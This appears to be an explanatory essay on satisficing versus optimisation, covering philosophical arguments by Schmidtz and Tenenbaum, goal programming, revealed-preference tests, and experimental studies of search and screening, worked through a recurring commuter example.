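Schmidtz himself raises a further difficulty with the larger optimisation, which is that a best life overall may not exist. His opening example is a man who must either go off to fight for a cause he believes in or stay with a family that needs him. Schmidtz thinks that people come to value their ideals and their families for their own sake, and that such goals tend to become incommensurable, meaning that no common measure determines how much of one makes up for a loss of the other. Telling the man to choose whatever will make him happiest doesn't help, because domestic happiness and the satisfaction of a career do not replace each other.

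In such cases, Schmidtz says, a person can still reject options that serve none of his goals. Staying undecided forever serves none of them, so it is rational for the man simply to pick. Schmidtz compares this to a case invented by the philosopher John Pollock, in which an immortal owns a bottle of wine that improves every day. It would always be better to drink the wine a day later, but never drinking it would be worse than drinking it on any day.

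So the larger optimisation is meaningful only where people can rank whole ways of living. A house buyer who knows that a free weekend is worth more to her than a slightly bigger kitchen stops looking because stopping is better overall. If she has no such ranking, she can say only that she found a good enough house and kept enough time for her children. That is closer to meeting several requirements than to maximising anything, even though Schmidtz presents the global optimum as the ideal.

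### Doing enough over a long period

In *Acting and satisficing*, Sergio Tenenbaum thinks an argument like Schmidtz's does not go far enough, because it still justifies satisficing as a way of doing best overall. He thinks defenders of satisficing face a dilemma. If they allow people to choose an option just because it is good enough, they must allow someone to take the worse of two ice creams that cost the same and are equally fattening. If they allow it only where looking further would take time or cause anxiety, a believer in maximising can agree, and say that the person satisfices on one goal to do best on all of them together. Tenenbaum looks for a case in which doing enough is the right standard even for someone with unlimited powers of calculation.

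He finds one in indeterminate ends, those for which the person has not settled exactly what would count as achieving them. In his example, Mary wants to run a marathon and also likes to sing, and she can't do both at once. She has not decided which marathon to run or how fast, and no exact number of minutes of training will make her ready. At any moment she would rather sing than go for a run, and one more second of singing will make no significant difference to her training, so each time it seems reasonable to go on singing. But if she always does so, she will never run a marathon, even though throughout this period she would rather be able to run one than sing on any number of occasions.

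Mary's preferences are circular. She prefers each slightly longer spell of singing to the one before, but prefers the beginning of the series to its end. If she paid a penny for every extra second, then like the commuter who bought back her own bicycle, she would end up with less money and in a position she would pay to leave. The usual conclusion is that something must be wrong with such preferences. Tenenbaum replies that nearly all our ends, even baking a cake, are indeterminate in this way, so critics need a good reason to call them irrational.

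His solution is to judge Mary both at each moment and over the whole period. At each moment, she may do what she most prefers, or she may go for a run because running is part of preparing for a marathon. Over the whole period, she must have run often enough to be ready. If she never trains, she has acted irrationally, although she did not go wrong at any single moment. She also fails if she trains at every opportunity and never sings, because she neglects the other thing she wants.

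Mary therefore can't pursue both ends without limit. The least she can do to reconcile them is to aim for enough singing, given that she is training, and enough training, given that she sings. Tenenbaum argues that she succeeds if she does enough of each, and that she doesn't need to rank every combination of hours. He accepts that some ends matter more than others, as when a parent puts her children's education far ahead of growing sunflowers. But he regards this priority as a further aim that she may or may not have, and thinks it need not determine how many sunflowers she should give up for an hour's tuition.

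A researcher could try to construct a full ranking by asking Mary thousands of questions about hours of singing and training, and she could answer them all. But she might make up her answers for the researcher, and Tenenbaum doubts that they would reveal anything stable about how she behaves or have any authority over what she should do.

Tenenbaum's standard resembles constrained satisficing, but it has no exact levels and applies to a period instead of a single choice. The commuter who required 15 points of exercise rejected the car because it offered none. Under his standard, she could drive on Monday without falling short, provided she cycled often enough over the year.

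### The objection to knowingly choosing less

The most serious objection to any defence of satisficing is that a person should not knowingly take less of what she values. If she knows that one option is better, the fact that another is good enough seems no reason to choose it. Schmidtz accordingly holds that a choice is rational only if the person did not recognise clearly better reasons for an alternative she gave up.

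Tenenbaum accepts much of this. He agrees that, other things being equal, it would be irrational to take the lower of two available offers for a house. He also grants that someone with a complete ranking of apples, pears and bananas should choose the fruit she ranks highest. Even a single end can make some options better than others, since a person who wants to build a house has reason to use bricks rather than papier mâché. His view can therefore accommodate the argument from dominated options, at least when the better option is obvious.

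He denies that Mary's case is like this. Whenever she stops singing to train, she could have sung for a moment longer and still been ready for the marathon, or at least she could not have known otherwise. So there is no maximum amount of singing that would still leave her ready. If she followed the advice never to choose less than she could have, she would keep singing until it was too late and end up with an outcome she finds unacceptable. Tenenbaum makes the same point about rich food. One more bite never ruins anyone's health, but a person who takes every bite he prefers will ruin it, so he has to stop when one more would still have been pleasant and harmless.

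A believer in maximising could reply that Mary should consider the risk. Suppose each minute she sings instead of running reduces her chance of being ready for the marathon by one in 10,000. If the marathon is worth as much to her as 20,000 minutes of singing, the expected loss from each minute she sings is equivalent to two minutes of singing, so she should train. If the marathon is worth only 5,000 minutes, the expected loss is half a minute, so she should keep singing. This would give her a reason to stop at a definite point, when the expected loss from singing for another minute rose above the value of that minute.

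But the calculation requires Mary to have an exact view of how many minutes of singing a marathon is worth, and Tenenbaum denies that she must have one. He thinks that if rationality does not require such a precise ranking when she knows what will happen, it does not require one when she is uncertain.

The reply is weaker if Mary compares a few training schedules instead of single moments. She may be choosing between three runs a week and four, and an extra run makes a noticeable difference to her training and her singing. If she prefers one schedule, all things considered, she has no good reason to follow the other, even if both would be enough. Tenenbaum can say only that she may have no such preference. Philosophers cannot settle by argument whether people usually have one, or whether it stays the same from month to month.

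## How the two accounts can be told apart

Observing a single choice rarely shows whether someone weighed her purposes or set a level for each. For example, the commuter chooses the bus because it reaches her levels of 30 for speed and 15 for exercise. That choice also maximises a score that is 1 for any option that reaches both levels and 0 for any other. The electric bicycle also scores 1, but she takes the bus because she comes to it first.

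*A model of choice from lists* (Rubinstein and Salant, 2006) shows that the same is true of satisficers in general. Its satisficer goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough, or the last option if none is. Someone who grades every option as satisfactory or unsatisfactory and picks one with the highest grade makes the same choices, provided she breaks ties in favour of the first satisfactory option or the last unsatisfactory one. So Simon could be right even if people behave as if they maximised something. The claim to test is that they maximise a score in which doing better on one purpose can make up for doing worse on another.

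### When a requirement looks like a weight

Constrained optimisation can lead to exactly the same choice as a weighted sum. Suppose a commuter can have any combination of speed, x, and exercise, y, on the frontier

x² + y² = 100

This example uses new scales, with x for units of speed and y for units of exercise. The possible journeys range from the fastest, at (10, 0), to the healthiest, at (0, 10), along the curve x² + y² = 100. One commuter wants the fastest journey with at least 6 units of exercise. Since 100 − 36 = 64, she can have 8 units of speed, so she chooses (8, 6). Another has no minimum and maximises x + 0.75y. She also chooses (8, 6), where her total is 12.5, compared with about 12.3 at 9 units of speed and 12.4 at 7.

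The weight of 0.75 is the rate at which the first commuter gives up speed to meet her requirement. Near any point on this frontier, a small gain in exercise costs y/x times as much speed, and at (8, 6) that is 6/8. If she raised her requirement from 6 to 6.1, her speed would fall from 8 to about 7.92. Mathematicians call this rate the Lagrange multiplier of the requirement. To use it, they replace the requirement with a price, λ, and maximise

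x + λ(y − 6)

They then look for the weight on exercise at which the best choice has exactly 6 units of exercise, which here is 0.75. Subtracting 6 from y lowers every total by the same amount, which doesn't change which choice is best, so the problem is now the same as the second commuter's.

The second commuter has a rate of exchange before she sees any options, whereas the first starts with only a minimum, and her rate depends on which options are available.

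A requirement that makes no difference to the choice has a multiplier of zero. Suppose the first commuter also refuses to spend more than £5 a day, and every journey on the frontier costs less than £3. Her limit is slack, meaning that she would choose the same journey if it were £4 or £6. An observer who estimated weights from her choices would conclude that she did not care about money, although she would turn down a £20 taxi. Requirements can also be too strict. For example, no journey on this frontier would meet a requirement of 11 units of exercise. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts*, a paper on engineering design, warns of both problems.

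*Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (2026) states that every efficient option is the best one under some set of requirements. Weighted sums can reach every efficient option only on certain frontiers. According to *An Extension of the Non-Inferior Set Estimation Algorithm for Many Objectives* (2023), they can do so if the problem is convex, which here means that the frontier bulges outwards or is straight. On such a frontier, an observer who sees one choice can describe it as either maximising a weighted sum or meeting a set of requirements.

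### When one purpose becomes cheaper or dearer

The observer learns more by changing the options while the person stays the same. Suppose a new cycle path doubles the exercise available at every speed, so that the frontier becomes

x² + y²/4 = 100

The commuter who requires 6 units of exercise can now travel at √91, or about 9.5, units of speed. She moves to (9.5, 6) and uses the whole improvement to travel faster. The commuter who maximises x + 0.75y moves to about (5.5, 16.6), where she gets far more exercise than before and travels more slowly. Her total there is 18.0, compared with 14.0 at (9.5, 6). If an observer fitted a weight on exercise to each commuter's choices, the first commuter's weight would fall from 0.75 to about 0.16 when the path opened, while the second's would stay at 0.75.

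A weighted sum is only one way to combine purposes, so the table adds two other combined scores. It also adds a constrained satisficer and a third frontier, x² + 2y² = 100, on which gaining exercise means giving up more speed than on the first frontier. Each pair lists speed, then exercise.

| Rule | Original frontier | Exercise cheaper | Exercise dearer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest x + 0.75y | 8, 6 | 5.5, 16.6 | 8.8, 3.3 |
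| Highest x^0.64 × y^0.36 | 8, 6 | 8, 12 | 8, 4.2 |
| Highest x + 0.75y, with no credit for exercise above 6 | 8, 6 | 9.5, 6 | 8.8, 3.3 |
| Fastest with exercise of at least 6 | 8, 6 | 9.5, 6 | 5.3, 6 |
| First found with speed of at least 8 and exercise of at least 6 | 8, 6 | May stay at 8, 6 | None qualifies |

All five commuters make the same choice on the original frontier. When exercise requires giving up less speed, the commuter who multiplies her scores keeps her speed and takes the whole gain as exercise. The commuter who gives no credit for exercise above 6 units makes the same choice as the constrained optimiser, although she is maximising a combined score. Those two differ only when exercise requires giving up more speed. The constrained optimiser then keeps to 6 units, even though at that point she is giving up speed at a rate of about 2.3 units per unit of exercise, while the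 other reduces her exercise to 3.3 units.

A researcher should therefore make a purpose harder to achieve as well as easier. Even then, a combined score with a heavy enough penalty for falling short would fit the results. If a commuter lost 3 points for every unit of exercise below 6 and gained nothing above it, she would choose 6 units on all three frontiers. The researcher could conclude only that the penalty was at least about 2.3 points a unit. A strict requirement is the extreme case, in which no amount of speed makes up for a shortfall in exercise, so an experiment can measure only how sharply the value of exercise changes at the supposed required level.

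### An option that no weights select

In the original commuting example, a commuter who wants the fastest journey with at least 15 points of exercise chooses the electric bicycle, but it does not come first under any positive weighting of speed and exercise. It beats the car only if a point of speed is worth less than 1.5 points of exercise, and it beats the ordinary bicycle only if a point of speed is worth more than about 1.69, so it cannot beat both under the same weighting.

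*ParetoChat* (2026), a paper on software for problems with several objectives, calls an option like the electric bicycle unsupported. It is efficient, but it lies below the straight line that joins its neighbours on the frontier. If the commuter drove on 52 days out of 100 and cycled on the other 48, she would average 38 points for speed and 19.2 for exercise. She would score the same for speed as if she used the electric bicycle every day, and slightly higher for exercise.

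If she chooses the electric bicycle anyway, she is not adding up these scores with fixed weights. But she may still be weighing her purposes if each extra point of exercise is worth less to her than the one before. Suppose the value of exercise is the square root of its score, and each point of speed is worth 0.25. The electric bicycle then totals 13.7, ahead of the bus and the ordinary bicycle (both 12.6), the car (12.5) and running (7.4). So the observer needs independent evidence of how much different amounts of exercise are worth to her.

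The choice also suggests that she judges each day separately. A commuter who required only an average of 15 points of exercise could cycle three days out of eight and drive the rest, averaging 40.6 for speed instead of 38. Tenenbaum's standard, which requires a person to do enough over a whole period, would allow this.

Constrained optimisation has its own weakness when options tie. If another vehicle were as fast as the electric bicycle but gave only 16 points of exercise, both would meet the minimum of 15, so the commuter might choose the worse one. *A Multiobjective Approach for Sector Duration Optimization in Stereotactic Radiosurgery Treatment Planning* (2021) describes the same problem in planning radiation treatment and uses a modified formula that rules out such choices.

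### Goal programming

Goal programming is a planning method that uses both targets and weights. The planner sets a target for each purpose and looks for the option with the smallest weighted shortfall. For purposes where more is better, she minimises

w₁ × max(0, t₁ − v₁) + w₂ × max(0, t₂ − v₂) + …

Here t is the target for a purpose, v is the amount an option provides, and w is the weight on a shortfall. In *Goal Programming*, González-Pachón and Romero (2010) trace the idea to a 1955 paper by Charnes, Cooper and Ferguson on a formula for executive pay at General Electric. In the early 1960s, James Ignizio used the method to design the antenna system for the Saturn/Apollo moon missions.

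Suppose the commuter sets targets of 40 for speed and 30 for exercise, which no option meets.

| Option | Speed shortfall | Exercise shortfall | Sum in points | Sum in per cent of targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 0 | 30 | 30 | 100 |
| Bus and walk | 5 | 15 | 20 | 62.5 |
| Electric bicycle | 2 | 12 | 14 | 45 |
| Bicycle | 15 | 0 | 15 | 37.5 |
| Running | 40 | 0 | 40 | 100 |

If she adds up the points, she chooses the electric bicycle, which no weighted total of the original scores could select. It can win here because she gives the car no credit for its extra speed and the ordinary bicycle none for its extra exercise. If she measures each shortfall as a percentage of its target, as González-Pachón and Romero suggest for purposes in different units, she chooses the ordinary bicycle. So even after setting targets, she still has to decide how much a shortfall in one purpose matters compared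 with a shortfall in the other.

In *Shared value economics* (2020), Salas-Molina, Rodríguez-Aguilar and Bistaffa call goal programming probably the most widely used way to put satisficing into practice. González-Pachón and Romero point out that its weighted form also maximises a utility that sums a separate score for each purpose. Both descriptions are right. The targets are like Simon's aspiration levels, but when results fall below them, the planner trades off one purpose against another, which constrained satisficing does not allow.

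Another form of the method avoids such trade-offs by ranking the goals. The planner gets as close as she can to the most important target and considers the next goal only to choose among options that tie. If the commuter puts speed first with a target of 50, only the car meets it, and her wish for exercise has no effect. According to González-Pachón and Romero, Amador and Romero reviewed more than twenty published applications and found that over a quarter of the goals made no difference to the result. If asked for their goals, those planners would have listed more than the ones that affected their plans.

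If the commuter lowers her targets to 30 and 15, the bus and the electric bicycle both have a shortfall of zero, so the method treats them as equally good, although the electric bicycle is faster and healthier. Setting targets that cannot all be met does not always prevent this. *Aspiration/Reservation-Based Decision Support* (Ogryczak and Lahoda, 1992) gives an example with two quantities to keep low, which could be hours and pounds. The efficient choices range from 1 hour and £2 to 2 hours and £1, and the targets are 0 hours and £3. A journey of 1 hour for £3 is then an optimal solution, because it misses the first target by as little as possible and meets the second, even though a 1-hour journey is available for £2.

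Ogryczak and Lahoda correct this by also rewarding results that are better than the target. In the simplest version of their method, the commuter works out how much better or worse each option is than each target, scores the option by the worse of the two figures, and chooses the option with the highest score. With targets of 30 and 15, the electric bicycle scores 3, the bus scores 0 and the rest score below 0, so she takes the electric bicycle. They call the approach quasi-satisficing, since a strict satisficer would have no reason to prefer the bicycle to the bus.

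### What choices reveal about satisficing

Economists often infer people's preferences from their choices, an approach called revealed-preference theory. *Search and Satisficing* (Dean, 2017), a set of lecture slides, explains why ordinary records of choices cannot test satisficing in this way. Suppose the commuter always considers her options in the same order. She takes the bus whenever it is available, and otherwise takes the electric bicycle if she can. Someone who likes the bus best and the electric bicycle second best would make the same choices. If the order may change from day to day and the observer does not know it, any choices are consistent with satisficing, because every option may be good enough and she may have taken whichever she thought of first.

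An observer who knows the scores has one more clue, because few people would prefer the bus to something both faster and healthier. Revealed-preference theory usually leaves out the scores and treats the options only as names.

Aguiar, Boccardi and Dean (2015), in *Satisficing and Stochastic Choice*, show that repeated choices can provide evidence about whether someone is satisficing if every option has some chance of being considered first. Suppose the commuter always drives when her car is available. When it is at the garage, she cycles on about half the days and takes the bus on the others. If she were a satisficer, cycling and the bus would both have to be good enough. She should then sometimes think of cycling first, and so cycle, even when the car is available. She never does, so she is not a satisficer with fixed levels.

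In their model, if a person sometimes but not always chooses an option from one set, she must have some chance of choosing it from every set that contains it. Her choices must also not reveal circular preferences. Someone who passes both tests may not be a satisficer, because a person who examines every option and picks at random among those tied for best would also pass.

A researcher who controls the order of the options can run a more direct test. Rubinstein and Salant consider a person who splits a list into two parts, chooses from each part, and then chooses between the two winners. A satisficer with fixed levels ends up with the same option she would have chosen from the whole list. For example, the commuter with levels of 30 and 15 picks the bus over the car, picks the electric bicycle from the other three options, and then picks the bus because it comes first in the list. If the electric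 bicycle came before the bus, she would take it instead. The order would not affect someone who always takes the best option, unless two options were equally good.

Order can matter for reasons other than satisficing. People may remember the last option best, or compare everything with the first. Salant proves in *Procedural Analysis of Choice Rules with Applications to Bounded Rationality* that every rule simpler than utility maximisation makes people's choices depend on how the options are presented. He also cites his finding with Marc Meredith that candidates listed first on Californian ballots win local elections more often than they would if order had no effect, but that alone does not show that the voters are satisficing.

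The list-splitting test can rule out some of these explanations, but a satisficer whose levels change can also fail it. Suppose a commuter first wants a total of 60 and lowers her level by 5 after each rejection. She rejects the car and the bus, which both score 50, and accepts the electric bicycle, which scores 56, because her level has fallen to 50. If the car and the bus had not been on the list, she would have started with the electric bicycle, rejected it and taken the ordinary bicycle. Removing two options she rejected changes her choice, which cannot happen if her level is fixed.

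Researchers can also record how a person's favourite changes while she is still looking. Caplin and Dean (2011), in *Search, choice, and revealed preference*, work out what such records must look like if she is satisficing. When the researcher knows how good each option is, the person must switch only to better options and must stop once her favourite reaches some fixed level. Suppose on Monday the commuter's favourite changes from the car (50) to the electric bicycle (56), and she stops there although the ordinary bicycle (65) is available. On Tuesday, with the same options, her favourite changes from the electric bicycle to the ordinary one. No fixed level fits both days, because she stopped at 56 on Monday but kept looking after reaching it on Tuesday.

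*Enhanced Choice Experiments* (Caplin and Dean, 2010) describes collecting these records by paying people according to the option they have selected at a random moment, which gives them a reason to keep their current favourite selected. It reports that in an experiment of this kind, which Caplin and Dean ran with Daniel Martin, many people stopped searching once they reached a satisfactory level. Another test, in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data* (Dean, 2017), uses records of which web pages a person opened. In this test, a satisficer should choose the last option she looked at, unless she looked at all of them.

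These conditions concern when people stop, and they assume that each option has a single value. A commuter who adds up speed and exercise and accepts any total of at least 50 could meet them all. To test whether she has a separate minimum for each, a researcher could offer her two options with the same total, such as the car and the bus. If she always accepts the bus but always rejects the car and keeps looking, she is not using a minimum for this total.

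Another problem is that a flexible theory fits almost anything. Giarlotta and Petralia suggest that the meaning of satisficing depends so much on context that its testable implications may be unclear. They also describe a measure by Selten that helps with this. In its simplest form, it is the share of choices a theory predicts correctly minus the share of possible choices it allows. Constrained satisficing with free levels and a free order allows all five ways to commute, so it is always right and scores 1 − 1 = 0. A weighted sum allows three of the five. If 80 per cent of commuters chose one of those three, it would score 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If a researcher had measured everyone's levels beforehand, those levels allowed each commuter two options, and 70 per cent chose one of their two, satisficing would score 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3.

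### Four tests

The table shows what a researcher should expect from the three main rules in four kinds of experiment or field study.

| Test | Joint optimisation | Constrained optimisation | Constrained satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
| An option improves on a purpose that is already above its level | It becomes more attractive | This matters only for the purpose she maximises | It makes no difference |
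| One purpose becomes cheaper | The balance usually shifts | She keeps its minimum and gains on the purpose she maximises | She may not change anything |
| The options come in a different order | It matters only for ties | It matters only for ties | She takes the first that meets every level |
| She plans for several purposes | She compares their combined results | She checks all the minimums before choosing | She checks all the levels before accepting |

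**Improvement above a threshold.** Suppose two commuters both drive. The first adds up points for speed and exercise, counting speed double, so the car scores 100 and an ordinary bicycle, with 25 for speed and 40 for exercise, scores 90. The second requires at least 30 points for speed. If a hillier route raises the bicycle's exercise to 55 without changing its speed, its total rises to 105 and the first commuter starts to cycle. The second still finds it too slow. A researcher should test many amounts of exercise, because someone may also stop responding if each extra point is worth less to her. Her response would then fade gradually, whereas a required level should produce a sudden change.

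When achieving more of one purpose requires giving up less of the others, a person with fixed weights pursues it further, but a person with a minimum for it may not. Habit can make the weighing commuter look like a satisficer if she has not noticed the new cycle path. Comparing people who have just moved to the area, half of whom have the path and half of whom do not, helps because they are less likely to have settled habits.

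If people choose whichever of the bus and the electric bicycle they see first, they are probably ending their search early. An optimiser with search costs would do the same, as would someone who accepts any option with a high enough combined score, so researchers need one of the other tests to find out how people combine their purposes.

**Planning together or one at a time.** Suppose driving to work takes 30 minutes, cycling takes 50, and a run that gives as much exercise as cycling takes 40. A person who plans her journey first and her exercise afterwards may drive and then run, which takes 70 minutes. If she considers both at once, she can cycle and save 20 minutes. A researcher could tell one group about both purposes at the start and a second group about exercise only after they had chosen a journey, then let everyone revise the whole plan. If the second group still drove and ran more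 often than the first, they were probably adding a separate action for each purpose. This result would count against joint optimisation, but it would not support constrained satisficing, in which a person checks every requirement before accepting a plan. It would better fit Cyert and March's account, in which managers attend to one goal at a time.

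## Evidence from choosing among options

Researchers have tested more thoroughly when people stop searching than how they combine their purposes. Several of the best-known experiments on satisficing give each option a single value, so the results can show whether people stop at an option that is "good enough" but not whether they set a separate minimum for each purpose.

### Stopping at a sum of money

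Andrew Caplin, Mark Dean and Daniel Martin (2011) had students at New York University choose among sums of money written out as arithmetic. An option might read "four plus eight minus five plus two", which is worth $9. Each set had 10, 20 or 40 options, and each option contained either three or seven additions and subtractions. In the first experiment, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option 38 per cent of the time and gave up an average of $3.12 a round, or 17 per cent of the most they could have earned.

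To find out why, the researchers recorded how 76 other students changed their provisional choices in 1,066 rounds. They paid the students for whichever option they had selected at a random moment. Of these students, 68 switched from lower to higher sums much more consistently than they would have by switching at random. They seem to have worked out the sums one at a time and kept the best option so far.

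The researchers then estimated the sum at which these 68 students stopped looking:

| Options in the set | Three operations each | Seven operations each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

A rule that students kept searching below these levels and stopped above them described about 86 per cent of decisions with the simpler sums and 78 per cent with the harder ones. Stopping at random would have matched the rule half the time. Students who found a large sum early also stopped early, so they were not just searching for a fixed time. Mistakes in arithmetic did not explain the results either. If the students had examined every option and sometimes miscalculated, they should have missed the best one in about 44 per cent of the hardest rounds, but they missed it in 81 per cent.

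The levels differed from those an optimiser would have set. They were lower for harder sums, as they should be when each option takes more effort to check. But they rose with the number of options, although the best level did not depend on that number and the students had seen a graph of how likely each value was. Caplin, Dean and Martin suggest that the students were following a rule of thumb from everyday life, where looking at more of a large selection helps people learn what is available.

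This experiment is good evidence that people satisfice, but only on one overall value. The students had to combine several numbers, but all of them were in dollars, so a dollar lost in one place cancelled a dollar gained in another. Simon's central argument was that people usually have no such exchange rate between their purposes. Because the experiment gave the students one, it can't show what people do without it.

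### Snacks and wine

A fixed threshold did less well when people had to choose quickly. *Search Dynamics in Consumer Choice under Time Pressure* (Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues, 2011) tracked the eye movements of 41 students at the California Institute of Technology who had not eaten for three hours. The students first rated 70 snacks from −5 to 5. They then saw pictures of 4, 9 or 16 snacks at a time and had three seconds to choose one. At the end they could eat the snack they had chosen in one randomly selected round.

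The chance that a student stopped after looking at a snack rose gradually with the snack's rating and never passed 50 per cent, even in the first two seconds, when there was still time to look further. A student using a fixed threshold would almost never stop after looking at a snack below it and would always stop after looking at one above it. The students also did not simply look at as many snacks as they could. The model that fitted best was a mixture, in which they became more likely to stop as time passed and as the best snack they had seen got better. When they stopped, they usually chose the best snack they had seen, 76 per cent of the time with 4 snacks and 69 per cent with 16.

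The gradual rise alone does not rule out thresholds. If some students stop at a rating of 2 and others at 4, their average rises gradually even though each student has a sharp cut-off. The 50 per cent ceiling is harder to explain with thresholds, because students with any threshold on the scale should stop at a snack they have rated 5. Their ratings may have been imprecise, or they may have wanted to see what else there was.

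This study also gave each option one overall value, the student's rating of how much she would like to eat it. Any student who weighed taste against health did so before the choices began. Reutskaja and colleagues also excluded vegetarians and anyone who had dieted in the past year, and these people are among the most likely to have a separate requirement that food must meet.

Giving people options with several features does not necessarily test whether they set a separate required level for each feature. In *A simple satisficing model*, Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022) analysed an online survey in which people in the United Kingdom made hypothetical choices among wines. Each bottle had seven features, including price, country and grape. Some people saw three, six or nine bottles at once, while others clicked to reveal up to nine bottles one at a time. Everyone could also choose to buy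 nothing.

In their model, a person adds up the weighted features of each bottle and takes the first one whose total exceeds her threshold, with some random variation. If no bottle is good enough, she compares them all and chooses as the standard utility model predicts. For example, if she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the first bottle acceptable and a 73 per cent chance of finding the second acceptable, the chance that she rejects the first and accepts the second is 0.5 × 0.73, or about 37 per cent.

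The researchers compared this model with the standard one by log-likelihood, which measures how probable people's choices are under a model. The table shows how much the threshold improved the log-likelihood. In the last column, both models also allow for people's tendency to choose bottles in certain positions.

| Bottles | People | Improvement | Improvement allowing for position |
|---|---|---|---|
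| Three at once | 554 | 3.4 | 0.6 |
| Six at once | 541 | 56.8 | 1.4 |
| Nine at once | 518 | 186.2 | 0.0 |
| Up to nine, one at a time | 424 | 2.6 | 27.0 |

When people saw all the bottles at once, the threshold seemed to help only because they chose options on the left more often. Once the standard model allowed for this, the threshold explained almost nothing more. The researchers had to assume that people read the options from left to right, which may be wrong. When the researchers knew the order in which people saw the bottles, the threshold improved the fit by 27 units, even after allowing for position. That improvement is unlikely to be due to chance, but over 3,691 choices it raises the typical probability the model gives to a person's actual choice by less than 1 per cent of its value.

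The evidence from the choices themselves is also mixed. People who revealed the bottles one at a time chose the last option they had seen in almost 60 per cent of cases, although more were available, as a satisficer would. But in just over half of these cases, the person chose to buy nothing without looking at any bottles, perhaps because they did not want wine or were tired of the survey.

Sandorf and colleagues define their threshold as the utility of a bottle that just reaches the person's minimum level for every feature. A bottle can pass this threshold while falling short on some features. A commuter who wants 30 points of speed and 15 of exercise would have a total threshold of 45. The car scores 50, so it passes, although it gives her no exercise. The model therefore describes someone who weighs features against each other and stops searching early.

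### A model with separate requirements

Stüttgen, Boatwright and Monroe (2012) tested a model much closer to constrained satisficing. In *A Satisficing Choice Model*, they recorded how people searched a display of products and what they chose. Their model assumes that a product is satisfactory only if it meets a requirement on every feature, so strength on one feature cannot make up for a shortfall on another. It also includes a rule for when people stop searching. The results strongly supported this rule, and the model was better than a multinomial logit at predicting choices that the researchers had not used to fit it. The multinomial logit is the standard model, in which people compare weighted totals with some random error.

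This study gives the most direct support of the four to Simon's account of several purposes. But the model differs from the multinomial logit both in having separate requirements and in letting people stop early, so its better predictions do not show which difference mattered. It would be more informative to compare the model with one in which people stop once they find an option with a satisfactory weighted total. If that model predicted the choices equally well, early stopping could explain the improvement without separate requirements.

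The participants also did not always choose as soon as they found a satisfactory product. According to Sandorf and colleagues, who describe the experiment as an eye-tracking study, people stopped looking for new products at that point but kept searching, perhaps to confirm that they had chosen well. Both findings can be true if people mostly looked again at products they had already seen. Simon's simplest rule has no such checking stage, although a person could check her choice without trying to find the best one.

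### Elimination by aspects

People can also apply separate requirements, one after another, to the whole set of options. In *Elimination by aspects*, the psychologist Amos Tversky (1972) proposed that a person picks a desirable feature, or aspect, and discards every option that lacks it, then repeats this with other aspects until one option is left. An online guide to behavioural economics, *elimination by aspects*, gives the example of a traveller who rules out hotels with fewer than three stars, then narrows the rest by distance from the beach, and then by reviews.

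The traveller uses a fixed order, starting with what matters most. In Tversky's model the order is partly random, and a more important aspect is more likely to come up first. Suppose a commuter is choosing among the car, the electric bicycle and the ordinary bicycle, and has four possible requirements:

| Requirement | Weight | Options that meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of at least 30 | 3 | Car, electric bicycle |
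| Exercise of at least 15 | 3 | Electric bicycle, bicycle |
| Speed of at least 45 | 2 | Car |
| Exercise of at least 30 | 2 | Bicycle |

The weights add up to 10, so she has a 30 per cent chance of starting with a speed of at least 30. If she does, she discards the ordinary bicycle. Two requirements still separate the other two options. She picks an exercise level of 15 with probability 3/5, which leaves the electric bicycle, or a speed of 45 with probability 2/5, which leaves the car. If she starts with an exercise level of 15 instead, she discards the car and then chooses between the two bicycles in the same way. If she starts with one of the stricter requirements, only one option remains.

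The probability that she chooses the electric bicycle is therefore 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36. The probability is 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.32 for each of the car and the ordinary bicycle. So she chooses the electric bicycle slightly more often than either alternative, although it never has the highest weighted total of speed and exercise. The weights in Tversky's model determine which requirement she thinks of next, not how much exercise makes up for a loss of speed.

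She checks all the remaining options against each requirement, so her choice does not depend on the order in which she sees the options. The electric bicycle is faster than the bus and gives more exercise, so it meets every minimum for speed or exercise that the bus meets. She can therefore never discard the bicycle and keep the bus, whereas a satisficer who comes to the bus first mistakenly takes it.

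But she may reject an excellent option for narrowly missing the first requirement she thinks of. If the ordinary bicycle scored 29 for speed, it would fail a requirement of 30 however much exercise it gave her. If she considered exercise first the next day, she might keep the bicycle. An observer who saw only one of these choices could easily mistake the order in which she considered her requirements for a difference in how much she values them.

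### Screening first and weighing afterwards

Many marketing researchers think that people use requirements to shorten a list and then weigh up what remains. Gilbride and Allenby (2004) modelled choices this way in *A Choice Model with Conjunctive, Disjunctive, and Compensatory Screening Rules*. Under a conjunctive rule, an option must meet all of a person's minimums to stay on the list. Under a disjunctive rule, it needs to meet only one. Under a compensatory rule, its overall value must be high enough. The person then chooses from the list by comparing overall values.

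Gilbride and Allenby tested the model on a survey in which 302 people chose repeatedly among six cameras, with the option of buying none. The cameras differed in features such as price, body style and zoom. They estimated that 92 per cent of people screened on at least one feature. Bell, Lee and Russell, in *An Empirical Model of Screening Rule Choice*, report that the conjunctive rule fitted these data best.

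The 92 per cent figure is uncertain. Wamhoff and Baumgartner (2021), in *A CBC-approach accounting to screening from both sides*, fitted a conjunctive model to the same camera data and found that about 72 per cent of people screened. About 46 per cent screened on one feature, 21 per cent on two, and only about 5 per cent on more. This differs greatly from constrained satisficing, in which a person has a required level for every purpose. Most people in the survey seem to have had at most one or two firm requirements and to have traded off everything else.

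Wamhoff and Baumgartner also tested how well the models predicted two choices per person that they had left out when fitting the models. They added surveys of students choosing smartphones and printers, and a third model in which people could reject an option for having too much of something as well as too little. The table gives the percentage of choices each model predicted correctly.

| Product | People | Weighing only | Minimums, then weighing | Minimums and maximums, then weighing |
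|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smartphones | 148 | 58.2 | 62.0 | 62.2 |
| Printers | 121 | 56.3 | 58.5 | 58.1 |
| Cameras | 302 | 44.2 | 45.6 | 45.2 |

Accounting for screening slightly improved the predictions for all three products. For cameras, the model with minimums correctly predicted only eight or nine more of the 604 choices. One reason may be that people who screen and people who weigh often choose the same product. Survey designers also usually avoid features so bad that people would reject them, which leaves fewer chances to observe people applying a requirement.

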